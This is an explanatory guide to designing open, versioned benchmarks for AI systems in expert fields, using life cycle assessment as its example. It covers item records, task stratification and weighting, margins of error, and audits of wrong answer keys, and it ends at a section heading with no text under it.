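# How to Build Open, Versioned Benchmarks for AI Work in Expert Fields

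## What is an expert-domain benchmark made of?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing how well AI systems perform. An expert-domain benchmark uses professional tasks, such as answering a question of tax law, making a diagnosis from a case history or calculating a factory's emissions. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to the text a user gives them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that is particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. It adds that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

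Each task in a benchmark is an *item*. The text the model receives is the *prompt*, and the answer scored as correct is the *golden label*. People write the golden labels, so some may be wrong. Together, the golden labels form the answer key. Larger benchmarks group their items by task type into *strata* and report a separate score for each *stratum*.

If the label is a letter or a number, a short program called an *automated checker* can compare it with the reply. An automated checker can also test a single property of a longer reply, such as whether the report it cites exists or whether the result has the right unit, but it can't assess the quality of an argument. For that, the benchmark needs a *rubric*, a list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. The rubric can be applied by a human expert or, at much lower cost, by a *model grader*, a language model that grades another model's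 answers.

As people find errors in a benchmark, they change its items, labels, checkers and the code that runs them. A *release* is a frozen, numbered version of all these parts. Two laboratories that report scores on release 1.0 have used the same test, and they can compare their results if they also ran their models in the same way.

Some sources use other names for these parts. *Best Practice* (2026) calls an item a "test item" and a model grader an "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder". It calls the whole set an "evaluation", where many others would write "benchmark". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, and is for people who run existing benchmarks. It does not cover building new ones or assessing whether AI can do specialised tasks at a professional level. However, one of its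 warnings is also relevant to builders. Deciding to automate grading can push designers towards whatever a machine scores easily and away from what they set out to measure.

### Life cycle assessment

Life cycle assessment measures a product's environmental impacts from raw material to disposal. It is a good test case for expert benchmarks because it mixes arithmetic, published sources and professional judgement, often within one question. The international standard is ISO 14040. *Environmental Management* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2009) reproduces its 2006 text. A study under the standard has four phases: goal and scope definition, inventory analysis (which quantifies the inputs and outputs of the product's life cycle), impact assessment (which turns those quantities into effects such as climate change) and interpretation.

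In a life-cycle assessment, the *functional unit* is the quantified performance that all the results refer to. Comparing two paints per litre would favour one that needs three coats, so an assessor might compare them per square metre of wall covered for ten years. The *system boundary* determines which processes the study includes, for example whether it includes making the tin. *Allocation* divides a process's inputs and emissions between its products. If a process emits 100 kg of carbon dioxide and yields 8 kg of one product and 2 kg of another that sells for four times as much per kilogram, allocation by mass assigns 80 kg of the emissions to the first product, while allocation by sales value assigns it 50 kg. ISO 14040 sets no single method for an assessment, so two competent assessors can report different results.

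An *emission factor* converts an activity into emissions, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity into kilograms of CO2 equivalent, a unit that puts different greenhouse gases on one scale. Companies can take their factors from the UK government's *Government conversion factors for company reporting*, which officials update every year, sometimes substantially. The factor for UK electricity fell by 26% from the previous year in the *2026 Government greenhouse gas conversion factors for company reporting* (2026), which also introduced a new method for calculating it.

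### One item as a record

That drop is enough to build an item on. The one below is an invention, but its source is real.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A company bought electricity in the UK and reported 100 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for it, using the government's 2025 factor. Recalculate the figure with the 2026 factor for the same number of kilowatt-hours. Give the unit and cite your source. |
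| Stratum | Emission factors |
| Answer format | One number with its unit, then one citation |
| Golden label | 74 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (accept 73.5 to 74.5) |
| Source, passage and date | UK government, report on major changes to the conversion factors, 2026. Row "UK Electricity", unit "kWh", change against the 2025 update "-26%" |
| Checkers that apply | Number within range; unit is a mass of CO2 equivalent; cited document exists and contains the figure; both factors come from the years in the prompt |
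| Release | 1.0 |

The item accepts a range of answers because the published 26% is rounded. A model that works from the two exact factors may get 73.8, for example, and should not lose the point for being more precise than the answer key. Anyone who doubts the label can use the quoted row to check it in a minute. The prompt specifies the years because a label for "the current factor" would go out of date with the next annual update, and the benchmark would then mark correct answers as wrong.

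This case is easy because it has one right answer, backed by an official document. An item asking how to allocate a refinery's emissions between its products would need a different kind of golden label.

### A first benchmark for the field

People in the field are already automating parts of this work with AI. *LCAi* (Tsironis, Medrano-García and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2026) repeats an earlier finding that this automation could save time and resources but lacks scientific quality assessment and norms for its use. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, October 2025) was a first attempt at such an assessment.

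They tested 11 general-purpose models on 22 tasks, which included multiple choice, summaries and requests for citations. Some models were commercial, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and others were open-weight models that anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They took suggestions for questions from a panel of life cycle experts and wrote new prompts that called for short answers, because they thought few reviewers would volunteer to read entire reports. They gave the models no search tool or supporting documents, because they wanted to see what a naïve user would get.

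Seventeen practitioners graded the answers on Zooniverse, a website for volunteer research. They were asked to have at least five years of professional experience, which was self-reported. Reviewers saw the prompt and the reply but not the model's name, and they followed fixed steps. They recorded whether the answer contained anything inaccurate or misleading, and drew coloured boxes around its citations to mark them as real and relevant, nonexistent, irrelevant or inaccessible. They then rated accuracy and explanation separately, each on a four-point scale from "poor" to "expert / better than human", and answered yes-or-no questions about format and harmful content. After 30 reviews were excluded because they were incomplete or came from people who had not signed in, 168 remained.

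Reviewers found inaccurate or misleading information in 37% of responses. The share ranged from 25% each for Gemini 2.0 Flash and the two Llama 4 models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. This measure is strict because a single error was enough to count a response. The accuracy ratings look milder, with model averages between 2.1 and 2.8 on a scale where 2 is "average" and 3 is "good". Llama 4 Scout had the only average above 3 for either accuracy or explanation, scoring 3.17 for explanation. Depending on the model, 67% to 94% of answers followed the expected format. Open-weight models did about as well as commercial ones.

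The models did worst on citations. Some made up (hallucinated) as many as 40% of the sources they cited, although the printed formula for this rate mistakenly counts correct citations instead of false ones. Reviewers found no invented sources from the Claude, Mistral, Amazon Nova and OpenAI models, but they checked so few sources that the true rate for these models could, by the paper's estimate, be as high as roughly 10%.

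All of this rests on little data. If each of the 11 models answered each of the 22 prompts once, there were 242 answers but only 168 reviews, so some answers had no review. Each model's averages come from about 15 reviews. The highest average for accuracy (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.83) is 0.72 above the lowest (Google's Gemma 3, 2.11), but the standard errors in the paper imply an uncertainty of about 0.43 on that difference, so even the top and bottom of the ranking are hard to tell apart.

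Only a handful of answers had more than one reviewer, too few to measure how far reviewers agreed. A check for reviewers who always scored high or always scored low found none. This check is weaker than measuring agreement, because two reviewers can give the same spread of scores and still disagree on every answer.

DeepSeek-R1 probably did poorly mostly because of how the survey displayed its answers. The page ran the model's working notes and final reply together without a break, which confused the reviewers. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. A chart of the inaccuracy question covers 196 responses, but the analysis covers 168 reviews. The discussion section reports factual errors in about one answer in five, and the paper doesn't explain how that fits with the 37% figure.

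Stronger models have since superseded all eleven, so these scores are no longer a sound basis for choosing a system. The study matters for its design and for the plan its authors made after seeing where that design fell short.

### The three-part proposal

Donaldson and colleagues want benchmarks for life cycle assessment to be open, versioned and task-stratified. Such a benchmark would combine public prompts from across the workflow, golden labels or adjudication protocols, and automated checkers for citation validity, unit balance and method compliance. They describe the proposal as consistent with earlier reviews of language models in the field, and most of it corresponds to problems they had just encountered themselves.

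Twenty-two short tasks are a small sample of a profession, as the paper acknowledges. The website also assigned answers to reviewers at random, so one model's average may be based on harder tasks than another's. The proposal calls for prompts on goal and scope, modelling the processes under study, matching activities to emission factors, and interpretation. Scoring each of these areas separately would show whether a model picks emission factors well but defines system boundaries badly, which a single average hides. Making the prompts public lets other people inspect and rerun them, but it also risks *contamination*, the presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data. The paper could rule this out because its questions were new, but questions published on the open web can end up in the training data of later models.

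Golden labels address the shortage of experts. In the study, a person scored every answer, so testing a twelfth model would have meant calling the reviewers back. Experts have to spend time writing a label and correcting it when needed, but the same label can be used to grade any number of models.

Many questions in this field have no single right answer. Published estimates for bioenergy cited in the paper run from −56 to 163 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule, depending on the system boundary and assumptions about soil. A benchmark that picked one number from that range as its label would penalise models for reasonable choices. The proposal therefore allows for an *adjudication protocol* instead, a procedure written in advance for deciding what counts as correct when experts disagree. A protocol that calls for several experts per item would also provide the second opinions that the study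 mostly lacked.

Checkers would do work that the reviewers did by hand or not at all. Looking up whether a cited article exists is tedious for a practitioner and quick for a program. The survey had no separate question about units, so if a model confused grams with kilograms, the error could only show up in a general mark for accuracy. (The paper does not define "unit balance"; it probably means both that units are consistent and that inputs match outputs.) Checking method compliance would address the models' trouble with following instructions. One answer left out the goal and scope that the prompt had explicitly asked for, and a large commercial model failed to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. A program can catch both errors. Checkers should not be relied on for more than this, because an answer can have real citations, correct units and all the required headings and still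 be badly reasoned.

The remedy for an ageing benchmark is to version it. The authors want the suite to log how each score was produced, so that people can repeat the evaluation when models change. This *provenance record* holds the model's identifier, the date, the settings, the prompt, the raw answer and the release. If each published number had one, readers could trace the gap between 196 and 168, and could regrade DeepSeek-R1's final replies without the working notes. The authors have made a start by putting their model responses and analysis scripts online.

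The answer key takes the longest to produce. Patouillard (2026), a co-author of the study, reported in a later talk that the field still had no database of agreed correct answers, and called for practitioners to build one together. In the meantime, Patouillard proposed grading by written criteria, with a model doing most of the grading. Tests on inventory analysis had shown that reference answers can be hard to produce, because only an expert on a particular industrial process could validate a full inventory of it.

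## How should the tasks be divided, and how should the parts be weighted?

Donaldson and colleagues modelled some of their life cycle questions on the syllabus for GCSE chemistry, an exam that English pupils take at about 16. A language model could answer every question of that kind and still be unable to carry out a life cycle assessment for a client. This is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence about the ability its makers want to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. The makers of a benchmark determine much of its validity before they write any items, when they decide which tasks to include, how many items to write for each and how much each task should count.

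### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that almost every benchmark it reviewed has a weakness somewhere in this area. A keyword search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing returned 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One reviewer coded each paper using a fixed list of questions about the ability under test, the tasks, the scoring and the paper's claims. A second reviewer also coded 46 of the papers. Agreement was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so the percentages are rough.

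About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from easily available datasets, another 27% took some of their items from such datasets, and 17% sampled at random. To compare models, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid.

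Tasks taken from convenient sources can distort a score without anyone noticing. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a good result doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers. Textbook exercises in life cycle assessment probably have a similar flaw, because they come with complete and tidy data.

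Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability and score its components separately; keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the result; choose items that represent the whole range of tasks; report the weaknesses of reused data; prepare for contamination; use statistics to compare models; analyse the errors; and argue openly for the benchmark's validity. Their review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out industry benchmarks and specialist journals, where a benchmark for a single profession is more likely to appear.

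### Drawing up a task plan

A builder needs a plan of the work to score the components separately and represent the whole range of tasks. The plan lists the tasks practitioners do, groups them into strata and sets the number of items in each. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) drew up such a plan for junior investment bankers in *BankerToolBench*. They drafted a list of tasks and asked 193 current and former bankers to rate those they had experience of by frequency, time taken, the harm a mistake would do and the skill needed. The bankers could also name tasks missing from the list. A second survey, of 129 bankers, identified the tasks where AI help would be most valuable.

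The team averaged the ratings for each task's frequency and duration, rescaled each average to run from 0 to 1, and added the two. Each task's share of the benchmark is its sum divided by the total for all tasks. Of the final 100 tasks, 37 are financial modelling, 30 are valuation, 27 are client materials, and six are everything else. Under this method, a quick daily chore can get the same share as a rare project that lasts months. Multiplying frequency by duration would come closer to the hours people actually spend. The team also asked about the harm from mistakes but left it out of the sum.

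The plan below follows the four phases of life cycle assessment in ISO 14040 and its companion standard, ISO 14044. Its weights are invented, and a real team would need a survey like the bankers' to set them.

| Stratum | What practitioners do | Possible item | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and scope | State the purpose, choose the functional unit, draw the system boundary | Find the flaw in a comparison of two paints per litre | 0.10 |
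| Inventory | Collect data on inputs and outputs, match activities to emission factors, allocate between products | Pick the emission factor for a given electricity purchase | 0.50 |
| Impact assessment | Choose impact categories, convert the inventory into impacts | Convert methane emissions into CO2 equivalent by a named method | 0.15 |
| Interpretation | Test how far the results depend on assumptions, state limits, draw conclusions | Explain which conclusion fails if the product lasts half as long | 0.25 |

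Making the list before writing the items also exposes gaps. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) sorts 16 major earlier benchmarks into 55 fields of work and finds that 13 of the fields appear in none of them.

### Phase, reasoning, format or difficulty?

Builders can divide the work by kind of reasoning instead of by phase. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for law, sorts 162 tasks into six kinds of reasoning. Four come from a scheme that American lawyers commonly use: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. The other two are interpretation and rhetorical understanding. In one example, a court must decide where a company has its "principal place of business". The company sells most of its goods in Texas and has a factory in Florida, but its chief executive and board work in California. A lawyer recalls a Supreme Court ruling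 that the phrase means the place from which senior officers direct the company, notes where those officers work, and concludes that it is California.

Dividing tasks this way helps diagnose errors. A model that fails to recall the rule may only need a reference text, while a model that misapplies it needs closer supervision. The scores are less useful to a manager deciding which jobs to hand over, because no one assigns rule recall as a job on its own.

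Donaldson and colleagues broke down their results by task type, but their types are largely answer formats. Grouping by format helps the person who writes the graders, but a multiple-choice score can mix questions about system boundaries with questions about impact categories, so a user learns little about either. *JobBench* (2026) divides its tasks by difficulty and occupation, with 65 main tasks and 65 easier ones across 35 occupations. That averages fewer than four tasks per occupation, too few to give most occupations a meaningful score. Difficulty also changes over time, because an item that was hard for last year's models may be easy now.

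Workflow phase is the best main division if users want to know what work they can delegate. The builder can label each item with its reasoning type, format and difficulty, and use those labels for diagnosis. Making each combination a separate stratum would not work, because four phases, six kinds of reasoning, three formats and two levels of difficulty would give 144 strata, most of them nearly empty.

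A stratum's name can be misleading. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, point out that a benchmark may sample a small part of an occupation but be named after the whole occupation. They examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, and found that in 13 of them a model could alter data from the source and still pass every test. A stratum called "interpretation" would have the same fault if its checkers only looked for a "Limitations" heading.

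Categories with different names don't always test different skills. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed a benchmark for function calling, in which models operate other software, and found that its 20 categories behave like seven independent ones. Scores for simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, for example, rose and fell together. Once a few dozen models have taken a test, its builder can run the same check and consider merging strata that always rank the models in the same order, though scores on those strata may diverge for later models.

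### How many items does a stratum need?

If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either way. With 25 items and a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/25) = 0.10, so the margin is about 20 points and the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

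The formula is unreliable for small strata, especially when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 25 items right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the model could miss some of the next 25. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small tests and found the usual margins too narrow. Even with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both easy to compute with standard software. For 25 out of 25, the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%.

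The items also have to be independent. Ten questions about one factory share that factory's data, and a model that misreads the data once may get all ten wrong. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school mathematics problems built from templates. The standard deviation of the score from one draw to another was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten variants each.

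A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ measures how similar results are for items from the same source. If five case studies supply five items each and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the 25 items are equivalent to about 14 independent ones. A task plan should therefore fix the number of case studies as well as the number of items.

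### Combining the strata

Let w_h be the weight of stratum h, p_h the model's score in it and n_h its number of items. The weights add up to 1. The total score and its variance are:

S = Σ w_h p_h

Var(S) = Σ w_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

The margin for the total is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Because the formula squares the weights, an imprecise score in a heavy stratum widens the margin far more than one in a light stratum. That seems to be a reason to give each stratum items in proportion to its weight. The table below compares this allocation with an even split, using 200 items, the weights from the plan above, and a model assumed to score 50% in every stratum.

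| Stratum | Items in proportion to weight | Margin (points) | Items in an even split | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and scope | 20 | 22 | 50 | 14 |
| Inventory | 100 | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| Impact assessment | 30 | 18 | 50 | 14 |
| Interpretation | 50 | 14 | 50 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | 7 | 200 | 8 |

The even split makes the total about one point less precise but makes the weakest-stratum score much more useful. A task's number of items doesn't have to match its weight, because the weight reflects how much the task matters and the number depends on how precisely the builder wants to measure it.

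A more refined rule, Neyman allocation, gives extra items to strata where results vary more. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it by minimising the variance of the total. Neyman allocation suits a test of one model better than a public benchmark, because the variation differs from model to model. If the estimates of variation are wrong, the total can be less precise than with simple random sampling, according to *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024).

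### How weights and item mix change the result

Weights can decide which model comes first. In this example, Model A is much better in one stratum and Model B in the other.

| Model | Stratum 1 | Stratum 2 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 82 | 58 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 71 | 74 |

Both sets of totals are correct. A firm that mostly does the first kind of work should prefer A, and a firm that mostly does the second should prefer B. With only 25 items per stratum, however, neither lead would be secure. If the two models' results are independent, the margin on the difference is about 18 points with the first weights and 21 with the second, against leads of 11 and 16. (Comparing the models item by item can narrow these margins.)

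Changing the mix of items has a similar effect when the total is the percentage of all items that a model gets right. Suppose release 1.0 has 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, and release 2.0 has 40 easy and 60 hard. An older model gets 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones on release 1.0, for a total of 80. A newer model gets 95% and 50% on release 2.0, for a total of 68. The newer model is better at both kinds of item but scores 12 points lower. Fixed weights remove this effect. If each stratum has a weight of 0.5, the older model scores 65 and the newer one 72.5, however many items each stratum has. This works only if each stratum stays about as hard from one release to the next.

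Published rankings have this problem too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one index. When it moved to harder tests in version 4.0, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported, although the models had not got worse. In September 2026, the company removed a test that had become too easy for the leading models, added harder ones and gave more weight to test sets it keeps private (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A chart that joined scores from different versions would mix changes in the models with changes in the test.

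### Who should set the weights?

Tasks can be weighted by how often experts do them, which a survey can measure. But this gives routine work more weight, and mistakes in a rare task may do the most harm. Drawing a system boundary might take an afternoon, but a bad one can invalidate the whole study. Weighting tasks by the harm an error would cause would deal with this, but that harm depends on who uses the result. A mistake in an internal draft does less harm than the same mistake in a public environmental claim.

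Equal weights avoid an argument over how much each category should count, but they are still a judgement, and they change whenever someone splits a category in two. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for example, gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Equal weights can also count the same ability twice. Sha and Zhao found that two of the six benchmarks averaged by the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96).

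The practitioners who will use the results are in the best position to decide how to divide the tasks and weight the parts. They should decide before anyone has seen a model's scores, so that nobody can pick weights that favour a particular product.

Builders can check how much the weights matter by recalculating the ranking with different ones. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that run a shop, recalculated its ranking of seven models under two alternative weightings. One left the order unchanged, and the other only swapped two models in the middle. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for survey respondents, the ranking under one alternative weighting had a correlation of only 0.50 with the original. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, random weights changed the leader in 38% of trials. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st out of 4,576 in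 mathematics.

Such a leader is a good reason not to publish any total. An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but in professional work strength often can't do that. The best model in BankerToolBench met just over half of the grading criteria, but only 2% of its outputs passed every criterion that the bankers considered critical. Still, buyers want one number, and if the builders don't provide it, someone else will probably calculate one with less thought.

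A sensible compromise is to publish the stratum scores and their margins first, then a total with its weights and at least one alternative set of weights. *Plausible but Not Valid* keeps its weights in a file that users can edit, so a firm can match them to its own work. For tasks where failure would be unacceptable, the builder can also set a minimum score that a model must reach whatever its total.

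## Where do golden labels come from, and how often are they wrong?

A margin of error accounts for chance in the selection of test items, but not for mistakes in the answer key, which is often wrong. In 2026, the makers of a leading mathematics benchmark found errors in 42% of its problems, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in a widely used programming benchmark to be broken. The errors to expect depend largely on how people produced the labels.

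### Four ways to produce a label

The cheapest method is to copy the answer from a dated publication, such as the UK government's table of emission factors. The typical errors are copying mistakes and faults in the source. Students helped collect the questions for MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) found some cases where the source gave B as the answer and the benchmark stored C. Other questions had lost the context needed to answer them. The paper found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed.

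Even an official source may be wrong. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives an example from a European regulation on plastics that touch food. The first published version made one laboratory test optional, and an official correction later made it mandatory. A benchmark builder who copied the first version would have a precise citation for a wrong answer, so someone has to check each source for corrections.

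A second method is for one expert to write the question and answer, and for another to solve the question without seeing the answer. The answer is hidden because a reviewer who reads it first is more likely to accept it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, used this method. If the two experts disagree, the answer may be wrong or the question unclear. Blind solving catches many of the usual faults, which are mistakes in the solution and assumptions the author forgot to state, but it won't catch a false belief that both experts learned from the same textbook.

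A program can also calculate the label. In life cycle assessment, it might multiply each input by its emission factor and add up the results. In *SciDocBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated training questions about scientific papers in a similar way. They drew charts from numbers they already had, so they knew the exact answers, and they let a language model reword the questions but not change the numbers. A program makes no copying errors, but one wrong constant or unit will make every label that depends on it wrong. The question's wording may also not match the calculation, for instance if the question asks for emissions per kilogram and the program calculates them per functional unit.

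The fourth method takes both the task and the answer from real professional work. SWE-Bench Pro turns past changes to software projects into tasks and grades a model's code by whether it passes the tests for that change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the typical fault is that the tests may require details the task description never mentions, because programmers wrote both for colleagues, often during long discussions. Published life cycle studies would cause the same problem. The carbon footprint reported in a study may depend on supplier data or a conversation with the client that is missing from the report, and then a model that sees only the prompt can't reproduce the figure.

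For a life cycle benchmark, copied and calculated labels are the safest place to start because people outside the project can verify them. They suit emission factors and impact calculations. Questions about scope and interpretation will mostly need experts, and some will need an agreed procedure instead of a single answer.

### The authoring record

Whichever method a builder uses, later reviewers need to know where each label came from. Experts wrote the 124 questions in SciDocBench. Each candidate came with a record of its source documents, question, reference answer, task labels, evidence location and grading method. A reviewer other than the question's author then checked that the documents were enough to answer the question, that the reference answer was right and that the instructions were clear.

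Recording where the evidence appears in the source probably saves the most time in a later audit, because the auditor can go straight to the right page. A life cycle benchmark also needs fields for how the author obtained the label, who solved the item blind, which constants and software version produced a calculated label, and when someone last checked the source for corrections.

### What audits have found

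FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, had errors in 42% of its problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so checking every answer independently is expensive. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version of 12 June corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, leaving 338 of the original 350.

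Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, has had several audits. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research, and found about 29% wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. In a revised preprint, the exam's makers replied that their own check of health-focused questions found an error rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute was therefore about how many experts must disagree with an answer before it counts as wrong.

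In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the entire exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models attempted each question repeatedly, and an internal team made the final decision. They passed 668 items unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for items that looked repairable, and the revised set contains 1,143 items. The remaining 689 were labelled uncertain.

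Some of the 1,143 revisions concern only the explanation, so not all of these items had a wrong answer key. Defective answers were usually incorrect rather than vague or badly formatted. The uncertain group matters more for a field like life cycle assessment. In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers could neither confirm nor reject most of the answers that had failed the first check. Zhai and colleagues published the uncertain items separately, with a note on the expertise needed to settle each one.

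OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. An automated filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before reading the automated analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34%. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the counts omit any broken tasks among the other 445.

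Some broken tasks can still be passed because their tests cover too little of the requested feature and accept incomplete solutions. That may help explain how the best models reached 80% on a benchmark where about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Any such percentage depends on what the auditors count as an error. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor (Claude Opus 5.5) judged the keys of 612 medical questions, most chosen because models disagreed about them or all got them wrong. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined each objection and upheld 125. Of the 445 questions that divided the leading models, 60 had a key that failed this audit. Only four of those keys were wrong and two were outdated. The other 54 questions were ambiguous or had another equally defensible answer.

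### What wrong keys do to a score

Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on sound items, and m the rate at which its answers match a wrong key. Then:

Observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + em

Suppose 10% of the golden labels are wrong. A model that gets 95% of the correctly labeled items right and matches 5% of the wrong labels scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%. A firm that requires at least 90% would reject the model because of errors in the labels.

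If m is the same for every model, wrong keys shrink the gaps between scores, in this case by a tenth, but don't change the ranking. But m can vary. A second model that gets 93% of the sound items right and matches 40% of the wrong keys would score 88% and overtake the better model. The second model might match that many if its training data included the answer key or the mistaken source behind it.

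Corrections have mostly raised scores without changing models' rankings much. Seven models gained between 8 and 12 points on the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, and none overtook another. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 did shrink from 15.5 points to 11.8, partly because, on the repaired items, Gemini had matched 19% of the original answer keys and DeepSeek only 8%. In the medical audit, removing the 125 doubtful questions raised every score by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie between two models.

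A stable ranking is less reassuring when the top models have similar scores. If three models are within a point of each other, a few wrong golden labels can decide which comes first.

### Why hard items have more wrong keys

Builders often drop items that every model gets right, because these don't help rank the models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which covers the language knowledge that teachers of early reading need, cut its English pool from 377 items to 140. The models had all answered the same 217 original items correctly, and their ranking was the same on the smaller set.

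Keeping only the items that models fail also raises the share of wrong keys, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of 2,000 candidate items have wrong keys. If models fail 95% of those 100 items and 20% of the 1,900 sound ones, the benchmark keeps 95 items with wrong keys and 380 sound ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% of the candidates to 20% of the benchmark.

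*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives the general formula θ = πc/f, where π is the share of labels that are wrong before selection, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive selection, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of surviving items with wrong labels. In the example, θ = 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.2375 = 0.20.

Guo tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose labels two other teams had already rechecked by hand. About 11% of the labels were wrong. One standard image-recognition model got roughly a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those images had wrong labels. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 models got wrong, 61% had wrong labels.

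Keeping about a quarter of the items multiplied the error share by four in the invented example but by only about 2.5 on ImageNet. The formula implies that about 63% of the wrongly labelled images survived filtering by that single model, compared with 95% of the wrongly labelled items in the example. One likely reason is that these models learned from ImageNet labels and so picked up some of the same mistakes. Questions with numerical answers should behave more like the example, because a model is unlikely to give the same wrong number as the label by chance.

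Humanity's Last Exam used a strict version of this selection. As its makers describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), contributors first had to show that leading models failed their question. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review, and prizes of up to $5,000 rewarded the best. If 5% of those attempts had wrong answers and the models failed 95% of them, about a quarter of the 13,000 would have had wrong answers before any expert looked at them. (This is only an illustration, since nobody has published the error rate of the original attempts.)

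Audits that start from failed items have the same bias. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro. The technology blog Useful Machines reports that 59.4% of them had material flaws. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500 if all the others were sound. Using 59.4% as the error rate for the whole benchmark would seriously exaggerate the problem.

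Benchmark builders can still select questions that models get wrong if people check the selected questions. Wu and colleagues ran each candidate for SciDocBench once through four models and removed it if all four got full marks. If all four failed, someone had to confirm independently that the evidence was sufficient, the reference answer stable and the required output unambiguous. ImageNet-A, another set of images that a model got wrong, supports this approach. Its makers had people pick out clear pictures of single objects afterwards, and Guo found wrong labels in about 10%, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The harder a life cycle item looks, the more review its label should get.

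### Using models to find suspect labels

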